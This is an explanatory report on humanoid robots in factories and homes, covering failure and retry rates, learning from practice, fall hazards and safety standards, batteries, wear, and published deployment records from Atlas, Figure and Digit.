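Everyone else on the line has to wait too. If 200 people work there, a two-minute stop wastes nearly seven hours of labour. With ten robot stations in a row, each succeeding on 98 percent of cars, at least one would fail on 18 percent of cars, causing about 69 stops per shift.

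A failure that the robot notices and repairs within the cycle delays the work by a few seconds. The worst failures are the ones nobody notices, such as a slightly crooked nut that passes to the next station. An inspector may find it after other workers have covered it with carpet and seats, or a customer may find it on the road. A single success rate combines all these failures, so two robots that both succeed 98 percent of the time can differ greatly in value.

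Factories can reduce the effect of stops by keeping a small stock of finished work between stations. This is one reason parts sequencing, the first job Hyundai plans for Atlas, is a sensible choice. A robot that fills racks 20 minutes ahead of the line can be stuck for two minutes without delaying the line, provided it catches up afterwards.

### Noticing a failure, retrying and asking for help

Robots can often detect failures with simple checks. If a gripper closes completely, it is not holding anything. If the force never peaks while a robot inserts a plug, the plug has probably not latched. Subtler failures need a learned detector, typically a neural network that estimates from camera images whether the task is still going well.

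As the robot improves, a larger share of such a detector's alarms are false. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of failures but raises a false alarm in 2 percent of good cycles. At a success rate of 98 percent, it produces about seven real alarms and seven false ones per shift. At 99.9 percent, it produces nearly eight false alarms per shift but a real one only about every third shift. More than 95 percent of alarms are then false, and an attendant who keeps finding nothing wrong will start to ignore them. A very reliable robot therefore needs a detector with a very low false-alarm rate.

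Once it has noticed a failure, the robot can try again. If it detects a share *d* of its failures and a second attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the overall success rate becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*)*dr*

With *p* and *r* both at 90.2 percent and *d* at 90 percent, one retry raises the success rate to 98 percent. Xiaomi reported the same rate in July, so a jump of this size doesn't require a better first attempt. However, the calculation assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the nut is misshapen, the second attempt will fail too. If persistent causes like this halved the success rate of retries, the overall rate would reach only 94 percent. A retry also has to fit into the takt time, which is easy for a five-second grasp but impossible for a 60-second one.

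The robot can also ask a person before it acts. This makes sense when

*q* · *C*_failure > *C*_question

where *q* is the chance that the robot will fail without help and the two *C*s are the costs. If answering a question remotely takes half a minute and a failure costs the equivalent of 50 minutes of labour, the robot should ask whenever *q* exceeds 1 percent. A robot that picks parts into a bin with no deadline should ask much less readily. The hard part is estimating *q*, since neural networks are often confident when they are wrong, especially about objects unlike those in their training data. Asking reduces the damage from failures without making the policy any more capable, and each question still takes up somebody's time.

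### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A robot can work around its policy's weaknesses by retrying or asking questions. To remove those weaknesses, developers can let the robot practise the job and train the policy on the results. Practice supplies examples of the policy's own mistakes, which demonstrations by skilled operators mostly lack.

Physical Intelligence built this into π∗0.6, a successor to its π0.5 model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call the method RECAP in *π∗0.6*. They pretrain the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, fine-tune it on the chosen task, and then improve it in rounds.

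1. **Let the robot try.** It attempts the task hundreds of times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an expert watches and takes over by teleoperation when the robot makes a serious mistake.
2. **Train a value function.** This is a second network that estimates, from the camera images and the instruction, how many time steps remain until the robot succeeds. Failed attempts count as a very large number of steps.
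3. **Score each action.** The score, called the advantage, measures whether an action brought success closer than expected.
4. **Retrain the policy on everything.** Each action carries a label stating whether its advantage was good or bad. Human corrections always count as good. When the robot goes back to work, the software asks only for good actions.

The advantage of the action taken at time *t* is

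*A* = (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + *V*(*o*ₜ₊ₙ) − *V*(*o*ₜ)

Here *r* is the reward, which is −1 for every time step before the end, and *V* is the value function, equal to minus the expected number of remaining steps. Suppose the network predicts 400 more steps when the robot reaches for a shirt sleeve. Fifty steps later it predicts 300. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, so the movement saved 50 steps. If the sleeve had slipped and the estimate had risen to 420, the advantage would have been −70. The value function can also detect failures, because its estimate gets worse when something goes wrong.

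The labels let the policy learn from bad attempts as well as good ones. Amin and colleagues compared this method with two established ones on the same data from the shirt-folding task, and the policies trained with the established methods folded far fewer items per hour. One of those methods tended to produce slow policies, probably in part because it discards or gives little weight to much of the data.

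The robot was a pair of fixed arms with two-fingered grippers, so the experiments did not test balance or walking. The tasks were still fairly demanding, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished within a time limit.

| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Success already near its maximum, throughput up by 50% |
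| Fold varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Throughput doubled after two rounds |

Throughput means successful completions per hour, so it depends on both speed and reliability. The final model succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on every task except varied laundry. Most of the remaining failures with boxes occurred because the robot ran out of time, which an employer might tolerate more readily than a crushed box.

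In one experiment, Amin and colleagues laid a T-shirt on the table in a way that often led the original policy to fold it with the collar facing down, and counted only collar-up folds as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. This is good evidence that practice can remove a known and frequent mistake, but the test used one shirt in one starting position, so it doesn't show how many other mistakes would appear with different shirts.

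Practice also takes a lot of robot time and human labor. Each round of box assembly consisted of 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with an expert ready to intervene, up to 160 robot-hours in total. Throughput fell after the first round and rose after the second. People had to label the outcomes and reset the scene.

Cutting the failure rate from 10 percent to one in 379 jobs would mean halving it a little more than five times, and each halving is likely to be harder than the last. At 10 percent, 600 attempts contain about 60 failures to learn from. At 1 percent they contain about six, and at 0.1 percent most likely one or none. To collect 60 failures at that lowest rate, a robot would have to do about 60,000 jobs, or 158 shifts. A hundred robots could do them in two shifts.

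### Long runs without help

Amin and colleagues also had π∗0.6 make espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. In 13 hours it could attempt more than 230 espressos, and at a 90 percent success rate about 23 of those would fail. A robot can run for a long time despite many failures, as long as none of them leaves it stuck. Failures matter more on a car assembly line, where a misplaced nut moves down the line with the car, than in making coffee, where a spilled drink is easy to throw away.

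In November 2026 Xiaomi announced that humanoids had worked a full eight-hour shift at its side-cover station. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that the robots met the day's production requirement and corrected their own errors. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) adds that two humanoids worked alongside mobile robots and that, by Xiaomi's account, nobody had to intervene. It also cites the news site Electrek's criticism that Xiaomi gave neither the number of parts nor the success rate.

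If the claim is right, it is a considerable improvement on the three hours in March. In July the robots succeeded only 90 percent of the time at this station, so either the policy improved a great deal or the robots corrected dozens of errors themselves. Either would be good news for unsupervised work. But one shift without an intervention is weak evidence about the next, because by the same reasoning as for the 1,134 jobs, it is consistent with a true average of up to three interventions per shift. The evidence is even weaker if Xiaomi tried several shifts and reported the best. Three consecutive weeks of shifts, with every intervention listed, would be far more convincing.

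The humanoid makers Figure, Agility Robotics and AgiBot have also reported longer deployments. Among robots without legs, Generalist AI's GEN-1 averaged a 99 percent success rate across three tasks in April. At Xiaomi's pace of work, that rate would still mean about four failures per shift. eWeek's *Xiaomi's New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026) reports that Lu Weibing, a Xiaomi executive, thinks humanoids are some way from mass commercialisation despite the company's progress.

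### Do rare failures keep falling?

Between March and July, Xiaomi cut its failure rate at the nut station from 9.8 to 2 percent, nearly a factor of five in four months. At that pace, the station would pass a 99.7 percent success rate around mid-December 2026. This is a reasonable ground for optimism, but two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, and there is a specific reason progress might slow.

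Failures may have a few common causes and a great many rare ones, a pattern known as a long tail. For example, a robot might fail on 10 percent of jobs, with nine common causes accounting for 1 percentage point each and 1,000 rare events, each occurring once in 100,000 jobs, accounting for the last point. Engineers could find and fix the common causes within weeks, raising the success rate to 99 percent. Reaching 99.7 percent would require them to deal with about 700 of the rare events, and a single robot would meet each one only about once in 264 shifts. A fleet of 1,000 robots would meet each one almost four times per shift. More data helps whether or not failures have a long tail, but when they do, the amount needed for each further gain grows very quickly unless the policy can generalise from one rare event to others.

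Self-driving cars are the best-tested case. California required companies to report how often a safety driver had to take over from the software during tests. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, reported about 1,200 miles between takeovers in 2015, 5,100 in 2016, 5,600 in 2017, 11,000 in 2018, 13,000 in 2019 and 30,000 in 2020. The distance grew 25-fold in five years, so failures kept getting rarer, but progress was uneven. The distance roughly quadrupled in 2016 and barely grew in 2017. These figures are rough because they depend on where a company tests and which takeovers it counts.

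Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, eleven years after the project started and long after its cars first looked competent in videos. Holm notes that in 2026 the industry, after more than $200 billion of investment, still kept its cars to mapped and approved areas. An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 is an example of the rare situations driverless cars must handle. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally safe after a collision, but here the recovery routine did harm because the software had misjudged the situation. A humanoid that retries a jammed insertion with more force could make a similar mistake.

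The comparison with cars is too pessimistic for factories because a failure there usually does less harm. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car is at least that safe, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. The equivalent test for one failed nut per shift takes 24 hours without a failure. A factory robot can also stop when uncertain, and its owner can redesign a fixture that causes trouble, whereas a car company has to accept the roads as they are. For failures that endanger people, however, a humanoid needs to meet a standard much closer to that for cars.

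In other respects robots have the harder problem. Driving is one task with few controls, and human drivers can record useful data on ordinary trips. A car also mostly has to avoid touching things, while a robot doing manual work has to touch them, and each new job brings new ways to fail. If Hyundai moves Atlas from sequencing parts to assembling them, experience with racks and containers will help with walking and perhaps with recognising parts, but most of the rare failures in assembly will be new.

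How often a robot fails may matter less in a home than in a factory, but the consequences of each failure may matter more. A robot that does 20 chores a day and succeeds at 99 percent of them would need help about once every five days. Many owners would tolerate that if the robot only dropped a sock, but they would be less patient if it left a tap running. The robot may also get stuck while the owner is at work, so a problem that takes two minutes to fix can stop it from working all day.

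## Safety near people, battery life and wear

A robot that works unsupervised also has to be safe when something breaks, and the usual safeguard for industrial robots does not work on Atlas. When someone opens the gate of a robot cell or presses the emergency stop, a circuit cuts power to the arm's motors and brakes lock its joints. The arm stays in place because its base is bolted to the floor. A walking humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. Locking its joints would not help much, because a rigid body still topples if its center of mass is not above its feet.

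### The energy of a fall

The energy a robot releases in falling is its mass times gravitational acceleration times the drop of its centre of mass. Atlas weighs 90 kilograms and stands 1.9 metres tall. If its centre of mass is halfway up, at 0.95 metres, and ends 0.15 metres above the floor, the drop is 0.8 metres:

*E* = 90 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 710 joules

A 30-kilogram load falling the same distance would add about 235 joules. If Atlas toppled without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 7.5 metres per second (27 kilometres per hour).

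The limits for robots that share space with people are far lower. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, limits a brief blow to the chest to 280 newtons. It models the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, so the energy limit is 280²/(2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. Atlas's fall releases about 450 times as much. Most of that energy would normally go into the floor and the robot's body, but even 1 percent of it would be more than four times the chest limit. The limits for the head are lower still.

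*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, treats falls as the hazard that most clearly separates humanoids from other robots. A humanoid that tips over can injure someone it was not working with or touching, and could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath. The humanoids surveyed in the report averaged 66 kilograms and 1.63 metres. Atlas would fall with an estimated 60 percent more energy than a robot of that size.

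A robot with working motors can make its fall less dangerous by crouching, turning away from people or sinking to its knees. A small backup battery could power these movements if the main supply failed, but it would not help if the fault were in a knee.

### What the standards cover

Factories rely on safety standards to show regulators and insurers that a machine is acceptable. When the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) proposed a new standard for balancing robots, it explained why no existing standard fits them.

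| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open for a walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | The risks of moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes machines that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Does not apply to industrial sites |
| ISO 25785-1, in preparation | Balancing robots at industrial sites | Homes, public places and installation |

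A separate draft standard for industrial mobile robots would not close the gap, because ISO left actively balancing robots out of that one too.

The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies only where the public is kept out. It excludes any robot whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under an operator's control, so it could cover an Atlas walking autonomously but not the same robot when teleoperated. A second part is planned to cover installing the robots for particular jobs.

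In mid-2026 the draft was at the consultation stage within ISO's technical committee. An ISO-wide round of comments and voting comes next, followed by final approval. Novanta, a components maker in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. But companies in South Korea expect a dedicated standard to take shape in about 2029 at the earliest, according to 김명희 (2026) in *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수*.

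South Korea plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027, 김명희 reports, although its safety certification centre for humanoids is not due for completion until 2030. Korean rules require fences or similar protection around industrial robots, which defeats the purpose of a robot that walks between workstations. On 13 October 2026 a government committee therefore exempted 20 mobile humanoids from the rule for a trial, according to *‘안전펜스’ 갇혔던 로봇, 족쇄 풀려* (서, 2026). PCWPlus' *Megjött a jövő* reports that the robots belong to the Korean company Robros and will work in or next to spaces that people use, in industries including chipmaking, cars and shipbuilding. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a broader approach in China, a draft plan to write those standards by 2028, with safety as one of several subjects.

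### Guarding without a fence

In the launch announcement for Atlas, Boston Dynamics lists "human detection and fenceless guarding" among its safety features but does not explain how they work. The established method is called speed and separation monitoring. Cameras or laser scanners measure the distance to the nearest person. The robot slows down when someone enters an outer zone and stops when they enter an inner one. In simplified form, the inner zone must extend at least

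*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d* + *u*

from the robot. Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ the time the system takes to react, *t*ₛ the time the robot then takes to stop, *d* the distance it covers while stopping, and *u* the error in measuring positions.

Safety engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose Atlas walks towards that person at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds, and then takes 1 second to stop, covering 0.5 metres. During those 1.2 seconds, the person walks 1.92 metres and Atlas travels 0.7 metres. With 0.2 metres added for measurement error, the inner zone must extend about 2.8 metres.

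That calculation assumes that a stopped robot is harmless, which is true of a robot arm but not of a humanoid. A stopped Atlas is still balancing on powered legs, and if it fell with its arms outstretched it could hit someone roughly 2.3 metres away. Adding that distance would extend the zone to 5.1 metres and more than triple its floor area, to about 80 square metres. Few assembly lines have that much room around each worker. The zone could be smaller if the robot knelt or sat down after stopping, but each stop would then take longer.

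Stops also reduce output. Suppose each one lasts 15 seconds, including the time for the person to move away. If someone passes every five minutes, the robot loses 5 percent of its shift, or 19 of the 379 jobs it could do at Xiaomi's pace of 76 seconds per job. If someone passes every minute, as they might in a busy aisle, it loses a quarter of the shift. A factory can reduce these losses by rerouting the aisle, but the more it separates people from robots, the closer it comes to fencing the robots in again.

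### Why a learned policy is hard to certify

The safety functions of an industrial robot, such as its emergency stop, commonly have to meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can usually show this by analysis because the circuit has few parts, their failure rates are known, and a second channel takes over if a part breaks.

That kind of analysis isn't possible for a policy with hundreds of millions of parameters. Nobody can list every camera image it might receive, and a small change in the scene can change what it does, as the simulated tests with moved cameras showed. A company could test the robots instead, but to show with 95 percent confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, it would need three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots working two shifts a day,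 five days a week, would take almost nine months to reach that total. Retraining the policy would, strictly speaking, restart the count, because the new network may fail in situations that the old one handled.

On ordinary robots, engineers can leave the learned policy uncertified by putting a small, conventional monitor between it and the motors. The monitor checks speed, force and distance to people, and cuts the power if the policy exceeds a limit. On a humanoid, the monitor can make the same checks but has no equally simple way to make the robot safe. It has to hand over to software that can bring the robot to a stable position, and that software needs working sensors, a model of the body and often a learned policy of its own. The part that needs certifying is therefore much larger than an emergency-stop circuit.

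*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies, most of which deal with physical safety, including ways to cope with falls and broken hardware. Fewer cover standards. Novanta reports that the ISO group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This leaves room for learned control, but manufacturers would have to work out what counts as proof that they have achieved those outcomes.

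Makers want to take humanoids out of safety cages within about 18 months, according to *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026). That would be by spring 2028, slightly before ISO 25785-1 is due even on the optimistic timeline. Koetsier quotes Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems they need for learning from every failure. iMerit sells services of this kind, but the comparison is reasonable. Continual learning also conflicts with certification, because it changes the robot and certification normally applies to one fixed version.

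### Batteries

The Atlas battery lasts about four hours, or about two when the work is especially demanding, according to Tribuna's *‘Atlas’, el robot humanoide que puede cambiar su batería de manera autónoma* (2026). Swapping the battery takes under three minutes. The table also includes a case in which walking to the station and back adds four minutes.

| Battery life | Working time lost, swap only | Working time lost, with four minutes' walking |
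|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 2 hours | 2.4% | 5.5% |

Even the worst of these losses is modest. If Atlas recharged for an hour after every four hours of work instead of swapping batteries, it would lose 20 percent of its time, and a factory would need five robots to do the work of four. Swapping requires spare batteries. If a battery takes as long to charge as to drain, each robot needs one set on board and another on the charger, and more if it does heavy work.

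The timing of a robot's absences matters more than their total length. Three minutes is more than two 76-second cycles, so a robot at a fixed position on a moving line cannot leave unless another robot takes its place or the line has a stock of finished work to draw on. The robot must also keep enough charge to reach the battery station, because it would fall if it ran out on the way.

### Heat and wear

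An electric motor produces heat roughly in proportion to the square of its torque. Ignoring the weight of the arms, lifting 50 kilograms therefore produces nearly three times as much heat as lifting 30, which is probably one reason Atlas can lift 50 only briefly. Standing still with bent knees also heats the motors. In a hot building, the motors can warm up less before they overheat. If a motor's windings can tolerate 120 °C, they can warm by 100 degrees in a 20-degree room but only by 80 in a 40-degree one, which cuts the torque the motor can sustain by about 11 percent.

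Mechanical wear is harder to calculate because it depends on loads and shocks that only long tests reveal. Figure has published one of the few such tests. On 19 October 2026 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced that a Figure 03 had walked on a treadmill for nine days, covering 348 miles (560 kilometres) in 1.2 million steps. *9일째 러닝머신 걷는 로봇…560km·120만 걸음 돌파* (이, 2026) reports that the test was meant to find how long the joints and drives last and where they break.

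The robot averaged 2.6 kilometres per hour, a slow walk, and each leg took about 600,000 steps. If a factory robot took 10,000 steps a shift, the total of 1.2 million steps would equal 120 shifts. But the robot carried no load, met no obstacles and drew its power from a cable, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). The test therefore did not measure battery life. Figure did not disclose whether it paused the test for maintenance or whether a single robot walked the whole time.

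Schock (2026) points out in *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03* that the robot was still walking when Adcock posted the figures, so nine days is not a time to failure either. If one robot did run for 216 hours without a fault, and faults occur at random, the result shows with 95 percent confidence only that the average time between failures is more than 72 hours, or nine eight-hour shifts.

No humanoid maker appears to have published an average time between failures, which a factory would normally want to know before buying. A robot that works 16 hours a day, 260 days a year, runs for 4,160 hours. For its 56 joints to cause only one breakdown a year in total, each must average about 233,000 hours between failures, or 27 years of nonstop running. Replacing worn parts on a schedule can help reach that figure, but only once the maker knows how long the parts last.

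Quick repairs make breakdowns more tolerable. A limb on Atlas takes under five minutes to replace, so even if a technician needed an hour to arrive, a robot that broke down every 200 hours would lose only about half a percent of its working time. Boston Dynamics has also reduced the number of different parts and designed them to suit the car industry's suppliers. By contrast, the custom parts in Figure's previous robot took so long to take apart that the company had most of the retired fleet melted down in a Finnish foundry, Le Fil Robotique reports. People will still have to maintain the robots, as Playter acknowledged while he was Boston Dynamics' chief executive, according to The Decoder.

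### Which limits could last for years

Battery life, heat and wear are ordinary engineering problems. Spare batteries, larger motors, better cooling and scheduled maintenance cost money but require no new discoveries, and a factory can start using robots before these solutions are perfect.

Quick repairs do not protect a person standing next to the robot when its knee fails and it falls. Making the robot lighter does not remove the danger, since a 30-kilogram humanoid 1.3 metres tall would still release about 160 joules in a fall, or 100 times the chest limit. A wide, heavy base on wheels almost eliminates the problem because it stays upright with the power off, but it cannot climb stairs.

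The chest limit may be an unreasonable standard for falls, because it is meant for contacts that people can expect during normal work. Factories already let forklifts weighing several tonnes drive near pedestrians because collisions are rare. By the same reasoning, a humanoid could work near people if it fell rarely enough. Suppose 1,000 robots each work 4,160 hours a year and someone is within falling range 1 percent of the time. One fall per 1,000 hours would mean about 42 falls a year within range of a person. To reduce that to one a year, each robot would have to work for about ten years, on average, between falls. Boston Dynamics has not published a fall rate for Atlas, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the robot is to that rate.

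Hyundai can avoid much of the problem at first by giving Atlas its own area for parts sequencing, where workers seldom need to go. Assembly jobs beside people will be harder to arrange until makers have a standard and a record of how often their robots fall. Homes will probably take longest, because ISO 25785-1 does not apply to them and residents have no safety training and cannot keep children five metres from a robot in a kitchen.

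## What humanoids have done in factories, warehouses and homes

A few humanoids do repetitive work in factories and warehouses, usually one task per site, and some of their makers have published hours and totals for this work. Much more of the public record consists of videos the makers filmed themselves. These videos can be genuine and still mislead viewers about what the robot does on an ordinary day.

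### How to read a demonstration

Cutting between takes is the easiest way to hide failures in a robot video. If a robot succeeds at each step of a ten-step job half the time, it will finish the whole job without a failure about once in 1,000 attempts, but a crew that films each step separately needs only about two takes per step. An uncut video rules this out, but the crew may still have discarded earlier attempts.

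A video's playback speed matters because a robot's usefulness in a factory depends on its output per hour. At four times normal speed, a pick that takes 80 seconds appears to take 20. Some makers show the speed on screen. When they don't, viewers can usually tell that a video is sped up from how fast an object falls or someone walks in the background.

A prepared scene is harder to spot. The crew can match the lighting and the position of every object to the training recordings, so viewers learn little about how the robot would cope with a different arrangement. It is a good sign when somebody disturbs the scene during the run, as people did in the Spot Workshop video of Atlas.

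Viewers also often have to guess whether a person is steering. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers on 28 October and found none that indicated when a person was steering. Three, all from the American company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous. One from the Chinese company AgiBot was partly labelled. Five, including three from Boston Dynamics, had no statement either way, and the site could not check the tenth.

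A robot may also be following a script. On an October 2026 earnings call, Elon Musk argued that many impressive humanoid demonstrations use routines that would not work in the real world (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Musk sells a competing robot, but his point is fair. A scripted robot is autonomous in that nobody is steering it, yet it may fail as soon as an object moves.

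In the launch video for the Chinese company Unitree's H2-X, the robot fights off an intruder, lifts a car off a trapped person and pulls a pedestrian out of traffic. The post announcing the robot had 14.7 million impressions. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news, the video never shows whether an operator was steering. Unitree labels some of its other posts "Fully Autonomous", as Token Runner notes, so the missing label is a mild reason to suspect a script or an operator. Unitree also claims the robot lasts about eight hours, but the caption describes this as standing time.

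### Atlas: more varied practice, no published results

Hyundai's plants receive parts in containers that each hold one variant, but the cars on the line differ in model and trim, so a person re-sorts the parts onto a dolly in the order the cars will arrive. Boston Dynamics chose this job, called parts sequencing, for Atlas. In a post on the company's blog explaining the choice, Jackowski wrote that a complete solution would involve thousands of parts of different sizes, shapes and weights, many of them in dark compartments whose walls block the robot's view. People also keep bringing new containers and taking full dollies away.

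Atlas must detect when a pick or an insertion has gone wrong and respond appropriately. Jackowski wrote that a robot that often needs a person's help, or damages parts, isn't valuable. By that standard, the most important figures for Atlas would be its rates of human intervention and damage to parts.

The tests so far have covered a small part of this job. In the test Jackowski described, Atlas moved engine covers from their suppliers' containers to a dolly. In the October 2025 test that CBS filmed at Hyundai's Georgia plant, it sorted roof racks. The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026) describes workers watching as Atlas practised "without human help", whereas Weindl writes that it worked largely without assistance. The accounts may differ only in wording, but readers cannot tell without a count of racks and interventions. During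 a separate demonstration for the CBS programme, Atlas fell while attempting a duck walk.

Atlas now trains in a mock factory, Hyundai's Robotics Metaplant Application Center, on the grounds of the Georgia plant. The centre began pilot operations in June 2026 and full operation on 22 September, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). The robots learn to prepare materials for delivery to the line and to sort parts into assembly order. Hyundai plans to make the centre about ten times larger.

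Boston Dynamics released a documentary about the centre on 30 September, co-produced with Hyundai and Bloomberg Media Studio. In it, Atlas bends down, grips a wheel and tyre with both arms and lifts them. It carries parts from a workbench and moves around a car alongside a second Atlas. Researchers stand beside the robot and watch its movements on monitors, as The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes.

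This is heavier and more varied work than sorting roof racks. But Atlas learns partly from teleoperation, so the documentary's footage of the centre could show either a policy controlling the robot or a person recording a demonstration. The robots are closely supervised, as is normal during training, so the documentary is not evidence that Atlas works unsupervised.

Boston Dynamics has published how much Atlas can lift and how long its battery lasts, but no success rate, cycle time, intervention count or hours worked for factory tasks. Outsiders therefore cannot compare Atlas with a human worker or another company's humanoid on these tasks.

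Atlas's first trials outside Hyundai are due in early 2027 at GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reports that testing has not begun, although its headline describes the robot as already "deployed" to a semiconductor factory. The companies plan to find out which tasks a robot could do there and what it would need, and then to start training for specific tasks. Nexithon Technologies' *Atlas Enters a Chip Fab Four Years After Spot Learned the Route* (2026) notes that the companies have published neither a list of tasks nor the number of robots. The agreement is good evidence that a customer outside the owner's group is interested, but it doesn't show much about what Atlas can do.

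### Figure at BMW

Figure has published one of the more detailed accounts of a humanoid on a working production line. Its Figure 02 robots spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. They took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture for conventional robot arms to weld. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two humanoids took part.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time, 90,000 parts loaded and 1.2 million steps. The robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. They had to place each part within 5 millimetres in about 2 seconds.

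The company also names three measures of success, and these are easy to misread.

| Measure | Figure's requirement or goal | Result achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 84 seconds, including 37 for loading | Not published |
| Cycles with all three parts placed correctly | More than 99% per shift | Not published |
| Interventions | None per shift | Not published |

*Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*, Humanoid.guide's summary of a Technology.org review, presents the first two goals as results. Many readers will therefore have seen 99 percent reported as the success rate of the best-known humanoid deployment, although Figure reported it only as a target.

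Figure's totals allow a rough estimate of speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts are 30,000 cycles, which matches the number of cars. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds, compared with the required 84. If the robots always loaded at the required speed, they spent about 44 percent of their running time on something else, such as testing or waiting for the line. They may also have been slower, especially at first.

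The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 five-day weeks with one robot working at a time, which fits Figure's reference to "six months of daily runtime". So the humanoids probably spent nearly half of the 11 months preparing for regular production, even though the task never changed.

The forearm broke down most often. It had to fit three degrees of freedom, wiring and electronics into a small space, and it was hard to keep cool. Figure 03, the next model, no longer has the circuit board that passed signals to the wrist or the cables that bent with every movement. Figure describes hardware failures as "minimal" but gives no number. Even so, months on a production line helped the company find and redesign a weak part that a short demonstration could hardly have revealed.

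Figure has since retired the older robots. Humanoid.guide reports that Figure 03 has moved to a parts-sequencing job at the same BMW plant, which is similar to the work Hyundai wants Atlas to do. Success rates from both companies on this job would compare the robots much better than their videos do.

### Digit in warehouses and factories

Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, has worked for customers longer than most humanoids. It mainly moves totes, the plastic boxes that warehouses use to carry goods. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes for the logistics company GXO since 2024. GXO repeats this count in its own announcement, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which makes the figure more credible than if it came from Agility alone.

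Agility's slides from October 2026 list three robots at GXO and give an accuracy of about 98 percent "while on-task", which presumably excludes time when a robot is stopped. Neither company has published how many totes a robot moves per hour, how much of the time the robots are running, or how often a person has to help.

New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) dates the start of Digit's deployment to June 2024, and The Robot Report places the 100,000-tote milestone in 2025. If Digit reached it at the end of that year, the site averaged about 240 totes per working day, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Three robots working full shifts would each have moved about ten an hour, which is slow. The robots may have worked shorter shifts, or there may have been fewer of them at first, so the hourly rate per robot could be considerably higher. At 240 totes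 a day, 98 percent accuracy would mean about five errors a day.

GXO plans to bring Digit to two more warehouses. Yet its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company has not made a return on its humanoids and expects that to take a couple more years. GXO is also working with two other robot makers, Reflex Robotics and Apptronik. It seems to regard humanoids as promising but has not settled on a design.

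Other sites have few robots, and the reported counts sometimes conflict. Schaeffler, a German maker of car and machine parts, said in July 2026 that three Digits worked in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight. New Market Pitch reports that Digit has worked eight-hour daily shifts at Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, since early 2025. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm contracted for seven robots after a pilot and was deploying three in April. The Latin American retailer Mercado Libre is also a customer. The robots' work at these companies includes sorting and machine tending, which means loading a machine and removing what it has made.

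Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours in total. Three robots at GXO and three at Schaeffler, each working one shift every weekday, would have worked about 25,000 hours by October 2026. Agility does not break down the total, so the rest could come from second shifts, other customers, earlier robots or its own testing. The figure of "nine customer facilities", often cited with the hours, refers to sites with a commitment, and robots may not be working at all of them.

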